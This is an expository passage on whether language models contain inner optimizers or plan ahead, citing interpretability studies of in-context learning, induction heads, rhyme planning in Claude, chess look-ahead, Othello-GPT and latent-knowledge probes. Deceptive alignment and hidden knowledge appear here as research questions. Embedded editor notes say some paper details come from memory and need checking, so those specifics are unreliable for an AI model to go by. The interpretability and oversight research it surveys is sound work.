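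This works even for a name that never appeared in training. Some of these heads also matched tokens loosely, for instance across languages, so the same mechanism might help a model continue a list of translated sentences.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Single-layer models, which cannot contain the two-step mechanism of induction heads, showed no such jump. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared together.

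Later work also found sudden changes. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, introduced in the LessWrong post on *stagewise development in neural networks*, that in-context learning emerged in discrete stages. They could detect these stages from the shape of the loss around the current weights, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

Olsson and colleagues measure something broader than what Brown and colleagues meant by in-context learning. A model predicts the 500th token of a story better than an early one partly because it has already seen the characters' names, which isn't the same as learning a task. An induction head finds one match in the earlier text and copies what followed, without searching or trying to improve a score. If all in-context learning worked this way, it would be a poor example of an inner optimizer.

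### Functions the network has never met

Copying and recognition don't easily explain how a network could solve a task whose answer is a new number. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such tasks. Each prompt used a new linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden weight and adds the results. The prompt listed inputs with their outputs, followed by an input whose output the network had to predict. The researchers drew the weights at random for each prompt, so the same function practically never appeared twice.

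The trained networks predicted about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. They also worked on some inputs unlike those in training. In the same way, other networks learned harder families of functions, including decision trees and small neural networks.

One could still call this recognition, with infinitely many possible functions in place of a list of tasks. The two accounts then describe the same achievement. For a linear function with suitable random weights and noise, inferring the hidden weights by Bayes' rule is itself a standard method for fitting data. The remaining disagreement is about how the network performs the calculation.

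*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), by Ekin Akyürek, Jacob Andreas and colleagues, showed that a transformer's layers can in principle carry out several fitting methods, then compared trained networks with each of them. Shallow networks behaved more like simple approximate methods, and larger ones more like the statistically best method. Probes could also recover the hidden weights from the later layers, although no one had trained the network to report them. But matching behavior does not establish the mechanism, so it was unclear whether training found the constructions that the researchers had written down.

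### How attention can take a gradient step

In December 2022 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a specific mechanism, and it is simple enough to derive. Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each pairing a list of numbers xᵢ with a number yᵢ. A linear model with weights w predicts w·xᵢ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Its loss is

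L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights from w to

w − (η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If the weights start at zero, every w·xᵢ is zero too. After one step they are therefore

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

and the prediction for a new input x_q, called the query, is

w₁·x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

An attention head computes something very similar. It compares a vector at the current position, also called a query, with a vector called a key at each other position, and uses the results to weight a third set of vectors, the values. In linear attention, a simplified version, the output is the sum of each value times the match between its key and the query:

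output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q).

If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is x_q, and the values are the outputs yᵢ times η/N, the two formulas are identical. A single linear attention head can therefore produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, without changing the network's own weights.

For example, suppose the prompt pairs (1, 0) with 2 and (0, 1) with 4, and asks about (1, 1). The weights (2, 4) fit both examples exactly, so the right answer is 6. With a learning rate of 1, one step gives

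w₁ = ½ × [2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)] = (1, 2),

and the prediction is 1 + 2 = 3. The model now predicts 1 instead of 2 for the first example and 2 instead of 4 for the second. A second step corrects half of each error, so the weights become (1.5, 3) and the prediction 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining gap, and after ten steps the prediction is 5.994.

If each layer performs one step, GPT-3's 96 layers would be more than enough for a problem this easy. Fewer layers can be enough if training produces a good learning rate. At a rate of 2, a single step gives exactly (2, 4).

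That works because the two inputs are orthogonal. Suppose the examples are instead (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 6, which the weights (2, 4) also fit. One step from zero now gives η × (4, 3). Predicting 2 for the first input requires η = 1/2, but predicting 6 for the second requires η = 6/7, so no single learning rate fits both. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers dealt with this by also transforming the inputs from layer to layer, which let them do better than plain gradient descent.

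### Whether training finds this solution

Weights that perform gradient descent can be constructed by hand, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each, and compared it with one gradient step at a well-chosen learning rate. The losses were the same, and the predictions were almost identical, even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Weights halfway between the trained ones and the hand-constructed ones worked equally well, which suggests that training had found essentially the same solution.

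*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, on suitable random linear problems, the weights that minimize the training loss of one linear attention layer make it perform one step of gradient descent. The experiment's result was therefore not an accident of one training run.

But one step of gradient descent from zero weights can also be described as a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians had long made predictions in this way, which they called kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues point out the close connection. The network can calculate this sum without computing a loss or comparing possible weights. A single layer could be called an optimizer or a similarity-weighted sum, and no experiment would decide between the names. The optimization description is more informative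 for a deeper network, where later layers reduce the errors that earlier ones left.

The most important simplification is leaving out softmax. GPT-3's attention heads apply softmax to the matches, so each head outputs a weighted average of its values. In the first example, the query matches both inputs equally, so each value gets a weight of one half, and the average of 2 and 4 is also 3. But a weighted average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4, however often the prompt repeats the examples, so the network would need other layers or rescaled values to reach 6.

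The researchers expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". They still hypothesized that language models learn from their prompts in a similar way.

### From regression to next-token prediction

These experiments also trained models explicitly to learn in context, since every training example was a small learning problem ending in a marked question. GPT-3's training had no such structure. In a 2023 follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues came closer to GPT-3's training by training transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence.

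The items were lists of numbers, and a hidden rule produced each one from the last. In the simplest possible case, each item is one number and the rule multiplies it by a constant φ. After 1, 2, 4, a network could find φ by minimizing

½(2 − φ × 1)² + ½(4 − φ × 2)².

The minimum is at φ = 2, so the prediction would be 8. The sequence itself provides the examples, because each item is the right answer for the one before. Each prediction is therefore a small fitting problem, and a network trained on many sequences with different rules would predict better if it learned to solve such problems.

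To use the attention formula, the network needs each input and its answer at the same position, but they arrive as separate items. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an early layer will combine neighboring items. Probes confirmed this. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier items. In a harder version, where each item revealed only part of the hidden state, the probe could recover about four past items. The first layer seemed to gather as many past items as the task required.

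This joining step is also the first half of an induction head, which links the two lines of research. Because copying and gradient descent both need this step, the probe result alone can't show which method the later layers use.

The researchers also designed a new layer, the "mesa-layer", that finds the best-fitting linear rule in one step. They reasoned that if ordinary transformers were already approaching such a rule over many layers, a layer that found it directly should help. Small two-layer models containing a mesa-layer developed internal representations similar to those of much deeper standard networks. In 2025 some of the same researchers built language models around a version of this layer, called MesaNet. It competed well with other designs meant to process long texts efficiently, but used more computation per token. This shows that fitting a rule to the context is useful for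 predicting real text, but not that a standard transformer learns to do it.

### Doubts about real language models

In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues questioned whether this theory applies to real language models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They objected that it relied on networks trained for in-context learning and on constructed weights unlike those of real models. They also noted that language models often give different answers when the examples in the prompt are reordered, whereas one gradient step on the whole set gives the same result in any order because it adds up the examples' contributions.

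The researchers then directly compared learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. In one condition they put the examples in the prompt, and in the other they used them to update the model's weights by gradient descent. The results differed in accuracy and in the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

This is good evidence against the literal claim that putting examples in the prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning on them. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that some layers fit a small temporary model to the context. That model would have its own few parameters and its own learning rate, so there is no reason to expect it to match an update of all seven billion weights. Its updates could also depend on the order of the examples if the network processed them one after another. But the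 narrower claim is hard to test in a network trained on real text, because nobody knows what the temporary model would be.

Theorists meanwhile extended the list of methods a transformer could carry out. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) summarizes work showing that a transformer with suitable weights can perform least squares and two related methods that favor small or few coefficients. It suggests that plain self-attention may not be suited to in-context learning in general and proposes a modified form.

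Disabling parts of real models is more informative. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. Across twelve language models, disabling the function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than disabling the induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many of the function vector heads had started training as induction heads, which suggests that the copying done by induction heads is a step toward a more abstract mechanism.

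It also favors task inference, at least for tasks that a short label can identify, such as giving a country's capital. A compact representation of "capitals" is useful only to a network that already knows the capitals. For such tasks, a real language model probably relies mostly on recognizing the task. For a rule it has never encountered, it needs some way to fit the rule to the examples, and gradient descent is one of several candidates. A single network could do both.

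### What kind of optimizer this would be

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer. The name is defensible for the small networks, because training produced a procedure that no programmer wrote and that adjusts some quantities to reduce an error. They say they chose the term to emphasize that training installs the mechanism, and they don't attribute any wider aims to it.

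A network learning from examples in the prompt chooses among possible rules for continuing it and favors those that fit the examples. Nothing outside the prompt affects a rule's score. Fitting a doubling rule (φ = 2) to a sequence gives the network no reason to prefer a world in which sequences double. The fitted rule also disappears when the prompt ends, so it can't supply the lasting objective that deceptive alignment requires.

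Even so, the inner objective can differ from what people want, much as in the example of the red doors. Suppose a network trained only on straight lines through zero receives the examples 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and then the input 4. A person would recognize squares and answer 16. The network would answer about 10.3, because the best-fitting line has a slope of 36/14. It would minimize its error on the examples but still give the wrong answer. The result is only a bad prediction, because the network takes no further action to make the line fit.

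The evidence bears more directly on the dispute between Steven Byrnes and Maxwell over how general a predictor's methods would be. Networks with a few layers, trained only on prediction, learned a method general enough to fit new functions from the family they trained on. That makes it harder to rule out a general search for plans just because nobody set out to train one. But fitting a rule to known answers is much easier than comparing actions whose results are still unknown.

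Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind described an experiment that did involve actions in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded programs learning simple games by reinforcement learning, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. When the transformer played new versions of the games, with its own attempts and rewards in the prompt, its play improved from one attempt to the next even though its weights did not change.

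The transformer had learned to predict the actions of a program that was improving at a task, so its own choices earned more reward over the course of a single long prompt. This is much closer to agency than fitting a line. The training data was unusual because it consisted entirely of records of programs improving at a task, with the rewards included. GPT-3's training text contains far less of this, mostly people describing how they learned from their mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained only to predict recorded actions can improve its own results, provided that the records show improvement and something outside the network carries out the actions and reports the rewards.

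<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the 2020 Krueger–Maxwell exchange on in-context learning is left out, because the researcher's fetch tool said that thread was not to be used and no decision on it is recorded. The supplied pages did not include the papers by Xie, Min, Wei, Olsson, Garg, Akyürek, Shen, Yin and Steinhardt, and Laskin, or MesaNet; their details come mostly from background knowledge and need checking against the originals. No 2026 result was available. -->

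## Do text predictors plan ahead?

A model can learn from its prompt without planning for words it has not yet written. In 2020, verse seemed a good place to look for planning, because a rhyme at the end of a line limits the words that can come before it.

### The dispute over rhyme

In July 2020 orthonormal, who had described planning as a stage the GPT models had yet to reach, took GPT-3's bad rhyming as a sign that it did not look ahead. The inference is natural, since a writer who starts a line with no end word in mind will often get stuck without a rhyme.

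Gwern Branwen answered that GPT-3 rhymed badly because of how it reads text. It receives text as tokens rather than letters, each represented by a number from a list of about 51,000, and two words that sound alike may have unrelated numbers. The network can learn that "snow" rhymes with "though" only by picking up the pairing from text, and it has to learn each pair separately. A poet who had never heard English spoken would have the same trouble, however carefully they planned, so GPT-3's bad rhymes were not evidence about whether it planned ahead.

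This explanation also fitted GPT-3's other weaknesses. It was worse at puns, alliteration and anagrams than its skill at similar writing would suggest, though it could discuss rhyme sensibly. It did better at anagrams when users put spaces between the letters, and at arithmetic when they put commas in the numbers. Both changes make the tokens more regular.

Many users tried to get GPT-3 to rhyme anyway, some to prove Branwen wrong. It produced common pairs that it had probably memorized, but failed when asked for rhymes with particular words. Branwen tried writing out the pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet, in several positions and formats, but found no breakthrough.

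That last result counts slightly against Branwen's explanation. If GPT-3 lacked only the sounds, supplying them might have helped, as adding spaces helped with anagrams. Perhaps its training data contained too little verse in phonetic spelling for it to use the spellings, or perhaps it also couldn't plan ahead. Branwen also predicted that, if tokens were the problem, larger models would rhyme only slightly better. Later models that still process text as words and word fragments do rhyme, so tokens made rhyming harder to learn but did not prevent it.

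A good rhyme wouldn't have shown whether a model plans ahead, because a model can write most of a line without planning how it will end, then pick a last word that both rhymes and makes sense.

### "A" and "an"

Steven Byrnes's example of the choice between "a" and "an" depends little on knowing how words sound, because ordinary text shows which article each noun takes. In late 2020 a commenter on John Maxwell's post about beam search used the example to test GPT-3, reasoning that a model that picks the right article must already have some information about the noun. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 probably did look ahead, and soon posted a second version of the experiment meant to improve its logic.

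Grammatical output is weak evidence of planning, because a model could choose "an" without anticipating the noun and then write "owl" instead of "tiger" to match. A better test is whether the probability of "an" changes with the preceding text. Suppose a story makes the next animal an elephant with probability 0.6, an owl with probability 0.1 and a tiger with probability 0.3. An accurate predictor gives "an" a probability of 0.7. If the story changes so that the tiger has a probability of 0.9, the probability of "an" should fall to 0.1.

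Even that result would not show how the network chose the article. It might represent an elephant first and then pick the article that fits, or it might have learned that "an" is common in stories of this sort. The experiment relied on GPT-3's outputs, which would be the same in both cases.

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen later looked for planning inside Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they reported that the models that succeeded had features that represented a coming word, such as "accountant", and caused the model to write "an" before it. The ability grew with model size. This supports Byrnes's guess about the mechanism, but not the claim that the 2020 experiment detected it in GPT-3.

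### Habits, preparation and comparison

A model could write as if it planned ahead just by learning writers' habits. Poets rarely end a line with "orange" when they need a rhyme, so a predictor can learn to give "orange" a low probability there without representing any later word.

While processing one token, the network might also work out something that only later tokens need, such as a rhyme sound or a particular word to end on. Later positions can then access this through attention.

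The most demanding possibility is that the network represents several ways the text could continue, compares where they lead, and adjusts the next word accordingly. Maxwell's internal beam search would have been an example.

Experiments can distinguish habit, preparation and comparison. If a model relies on habit alone, researchers will have no stored end word to find or change. If it prepares, changing what it has stored should change the later text. To show that it compares options, researchers need the same evidence as for an inner optimizer: the model gives each option a score, and the scores affect its choice.

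### Measuring preparation

Researchers had already found that a probe could partly predict tokens several places ahead from a network's activity at a single position. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the network computes something useless for the present prediction because later ones will need it. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the information that helps with the present prediction also happens to help with later ones. For example, a network that has identified a text as a recipe can use that fact for the next word and again ten words later.

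To separate the two, they changed the training. Imagine that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient for the shared weights is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ.

The terms with j = i improve the computation at a position for its own prediction, while those with j > i improve it for later predictions and so encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms, much as the informal experiments in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had done.

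A model trained this way can still use whatever earlier positions computed. It can also learn habits such as avoiding "orange", because doing so improves the prediction at the position where "orange" might appear. But training no longer rewards it for preparing for later predictions, so the difference in loss between an ordinary model and this "myopic" one measures how much preparation helps.

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task on which preparation should help a great deal. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is just xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

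sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer network can do this well by computing the sine of each number as it arrives, then adding up the last ten sines when an answer requires them. The current number's sine isn't used in the current answer, so the network computes it early only for use in later answers.

The ordinary networks computed sines in advance. A probe could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. The networks did this even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, so about 90% of the sines were never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). In that condition, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. A network that always answered zero would have had a loss of 1.26.

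Real text gave a different picture. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. It lowered the myopic model's loss by 1.93, about 94% as much, even though that model had no incentive to prepare for later predictions. In another test, the researchers gave a model the ordinary model's earlier activity and trained it only on present predictions. Its loss was 3.26, only slightly lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was giving up very little present accuracy to improve later predictions.

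Preparation mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family of base models, the gap grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. But the researchers' dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from models that had already completed ordinary training. Some of the gap may therefore come from having to relearn under new rules. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short for the plot of a story. GPT-3 is more than sixty times as large as the biggest model tested, so the trend suggests that it prepared more than GPT-2 did, but not how much more.

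*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined the features that Google's Gemma 2 had learned. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then checked which features the map used. Features that owed more to pre-caching, which means computing information early because it will help predict later tokens, tended to contribute less to the map's predictions. Being able to read later words from a network's activity is therefore poor evidence that the network prepared them. However, this result is about features in general, and a feature that stores the end of a rhyme could be vital in a poem but useless almost everywhere else.

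How much a model prepares also depends on the material. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained on artificial data. When the models generated strings from a grammar, where nearby symbols largely determine what comes next, their internal activity before the first output token carried information mainly about the next few tokens. When they solved path-finding problems, it carried much more information about later steps, even in models trained only to predict the next token. These results fit both sides of the 2020 argument, since nostalgebraist was discussing ordinary prose and Maxwell was worried about puzzles.

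### A couplet written by Claude

The most detailed evidence about rhyme comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They used it to trace which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

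They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation, with the rhyme and the carrot jointly favoring "rabbit" once the model reached the last word. Instead, they traced a process that began before the second line:

1. At the word "it", features for the rhyming sound became active.
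2. At the line break, these activated features for possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the stored "rabbit" features raised the probability of "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to fit. After a first line ending in "light", adding a feature for "green" made Claude write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, steering toward "green" changed the last word only when it was done at the line break.

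Lindsey and colleagues then inserted a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases. One of their published successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

These interventions are strong evidence that Claude prepared for the rhyme before writing the line. A habit of avoiding awkward words can't explain why changing one stored word at the line break changes the whole line. There is less evidence that Claude compared possible endings. It had at least two end words available at once, but the rhyme sound and the mention of a carrot could have activated both without any check on how good a line each would allow. Nobody found separate scores for the finished "rabbit" and "habit" lines.

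The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their features may have missed planned words in the others, or Claude may not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. The study is good evidence that this kind of planning happens, but it doesn't show how often.

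Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a fine-tuned assistant. Training that rewards whole responses can reward a model for setting up a good ending, so the couplet doesn't show what next-token training does on its own.

### Planning in base models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues compared planning in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They counted a case as planning only if the model represented a later word in advance and that representation affected the words leading up to it. On the poetry task, Gemma improvised where Claude had planned. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, switching between the two even from one token to the next.

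The base model already did some planning, which tuning refined. Next-token training can therefore produce some planning without human raters, at least in code. Gemma is probably much smaller than Claude, so its size could explain its failure to plan its verse as easily as its training could. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that size helps. The models they studied often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

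In a forum discussion of the Claude study, someone asked whether the mechanism was specific to poetry. The person who replied guessed that it was general, because so much writing requires it. In Python, for instance, a programmer can declare the type of value a function returns before writing the function's body. Gemma's behavior on programming problems is consistent with a general mechanism, but a model could still have a separate method for each kind of text.

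### A chess network

Looking ahead is much more useful in chess than in prose, because a sacrifice may make sense only in light of a move two turns later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied whether the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. Leela normally combines this network with an explicit search program, but they tested the network alone, on puzzles that a weaker network got wrong.

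The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board roughly as a language model treats a token. Jenner and colleagues replaced its activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Changes on the square of a future best move often disrupted the network's choice of current move unusually strongly. They also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Where there was a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

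This supports Maxwell's claim that training on the right answers can teach a transformer to look ahead internally. Leela's training was well suited to teaching this, because its network learns from moves chosen by a search program, whereas most sentences on the internet could continue in more than one way. Jenner and colleagues showed only that the network follows one promising line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines, as a beam search does.

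### The 2020 predictions

Byrnes's predictions fit this evidence best. He expected GPT to work with ideas that extend over many tokens and to keep several possibilities open without running a beam search, and the "rabbit" and "habit" features look much like that. Maxwell was right that looking ahead could arise inside a transformer and that rhyme was a good example, but the studies of language models have not found the search he described. The small gap in GPT-2 supports nostalgebraist's view that looking ahead would help little in predicting most text.

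orthonormal's forecast that planning would come later has also held up better than the rhyme test used to support it. Branwen had claimed that pretending well enough to be a planning author amounts to planning. For a couplet this is fairly convincing, since Claude's early words really do prepare for its last one. A couplet is still a long way from a novel, or a campaign to win an election.

### Lines of verse and outcomes in the world

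Someone could object that Claude already fits the definition of an agent on a small scale, since the end of a line is arguably an outcome. Claude writes "like" partly because that word leads to "rabbit" at the end of the line, and when researchers change the target word, it writes something else.

But the planned rhyme is an outcome within the text. The first line and the request for a rhyme determine which end words become active. As with the vacuum cleaner salesman's "buy", readers' reactions have no effect unless they enter the prompt. The target also lasts no longer than the text that evoked it, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude has a general goal of mentioning rabbits.

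In the 2020 discussion of GPT-3's planning, one commenter proposed an experiment that comes closer to testing for steering. Researchers would insert long runs of a nonsense word at random points in the training text. Once a run begins, the next tokens are very easy to predict. A model that steered toward text that is easy to predict might give the nonsense word more probability than its frequency justified, making its current prediction worse so that later ones would be better. The commenter expected GPT-3 not to do this, for the same reason as in the myopia argument.

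Another participant thought a model might learn to predict more repetitions if other random sequences in the training text repeated in the same way. That would be ordinary pattern recognition, provided the probabilities matched the data. Similarly, choosing "like" to lead up to "rabbit" in Claude's couplet can make a prediction more accurate, because human poets also choose their words with the rhyme in mind. By contrast, steering toward easy-to-predict text would make predictions on human writing worse.

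Planning within a text can still have consequences outside it. If a wrapper runs the programs a model writes, the same ability could help the model plan a program's last line while writing its first, and the program would then act on the world.

<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the supplied pages did not include Jenner et al., Nainani et al., or Hanna and Ameisen; their details come from background knowledge and need checking against the originals. The original July 2020 rhyme exchange and the Reddit posts on "a" and "an" were not supplied either, so the account of that experiment's design is general. The nonsense-word proposal is partly reconstructed from an excerpt. -->

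## What researchers could see inside language models before 2023

Most of the evidence about planning in language models comes from 2024 and later. During the debate, researchers outside OpenAI who wanted to look inside one had to study publicly downloadable models smaller than GPT-3.

Researchers had three main methods. Probes test whether specific information can be read from a network's internal activity. Interventions change that activity to find out whether the information affects the output. Circuit analysis traces, step by step, how the parts of a network produce one behavior.

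Researchers might in principle have used any of these methods to find an agent inside a model, but only if they knew what to look for. To train a probe for a goal, for example, they would have needed cases in which the model had the goal and cases in which it didn't, and nobody had such cases for GPT-3. It was easier to study things an agent would need, such as a record of its situation.

### Keeping track of objects

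*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether language models track changes that a story implies but doesn't state. For example, if a chest holds only a key and someone takes the key, the chest is now empty. Andreas later used the results to argue that models represent authors.

The researchers studied BART and T5, which learn by restoring missing or damaged text instead of predicting one token after another. They gave both models further training on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing liquids in beakers, and on text adventures. A linear probe, which can only weight the network's internal numbers and add them up, then had to recover the final state of each object. These are the percentages of objects it got completely right, compared with simple guesses:

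| Method | Beakers | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Guessing would have scored 81.8%, compared with the probe's 96.9%, but the probe was much better than guessing at whole situations. On T5, it got every object right in 53.8% of the text adventures and 14.3% of the beaker texts, while neither method of guessing reached 10% on either kind of text. Most of this ability came from general training on text. T5 did nearly as well on single objects without the further training, whereas a network with only the further training did much worse.

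To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took two texts that began with the same beakers. One described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. They took the model's activity for the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. This combination, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the original texts. BART reached 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

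The edit changed the output in the expected direction, though it often failed. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a test on the same kind of material that measured models' predictions instead of using probes. Its results contradicted those of Belinda Li and colleagues. The models predicted better when they were also trained on the true state of the beakers, so ordinary training had probably left them with an incomplete record of that state.

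### Why a readable fact may go unused

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose a network stores two numbers, a and b, and outputs 3a. If b is 1 when a beaker is red and 0 otherwise, a probe can read the color perfectly from b, but changing b has no effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, still gives this as a limitation of probes.

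*Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that a high score can also reflect the probe's own ability to fit its target, rather than anything the network has computed. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with its target. The forum post *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network but may instead be measuring the number of pieces on the board.

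An intervention is a better test because it allows a specific prediction. If a network uses its record of a beaker, changing "full" to "empty" in that record should predictably change what it writes about the beaker. But concepts overlap inside a network, and it may be impossible to edit its representation of a chess king to "safe" without changing much else. The edited activity may then be so unusual that the network's response reveals little about how it normally works.

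### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner experiment with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board.

The researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-style network to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games. The network received only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the error rate on ordinary games rose only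 to 0.02%.

Linear probes misread at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misread in an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe misread only 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained one.

The researchers then adjusted the network's activity until this probe's output showed a different disc on one square, while the list of moves stayed the same. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, because the network partly restored the real position from what it had already computed. If the network was using this internal board, it should predict moves legal in the altered position. In 1,000 positions that can occur in play, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal ones it predicted. Without the adjustment, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves in the same altered positions.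 In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

This is strong evidence because the network can't have learned the right moves for the unreachable positions from past games. Training on prediction alone had produced a working model of a board that never appeared in the data.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games had shown no sign of trying to win, but random games contain no strategy to learn. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games and compared which squares affected each version's predictions. In the random-game version, these were mostly the squares that made a move legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. But nobody tested whether it would choose different moves if the rules for winning changed. Such a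 change in its moves would have been better evidence of a goal.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well on the same network if researchers train them to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. The earlier linear probes had missed this simple record of the board because researchers had trained them to tell black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

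### Finding what a model treats as true

When the AI Dungeon character John failed to balance parentheses in 2020, people argued over whether GPT-3 had worked out the right answers and hidden them. In December 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al.) proposed a method that might help answer such questions. It tries to find whether a model represents a statement as true, without using the model's own answers or any known correct answers.

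For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". They subtract the average activity for each kind of ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "no" version is true. Training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one version has a probability near zero. Giving both versions a probability of 0.5 makes the first term zero but the second 0.25, for a total loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while giving both versions a probability of 0.9 results in a loss of 1.45.

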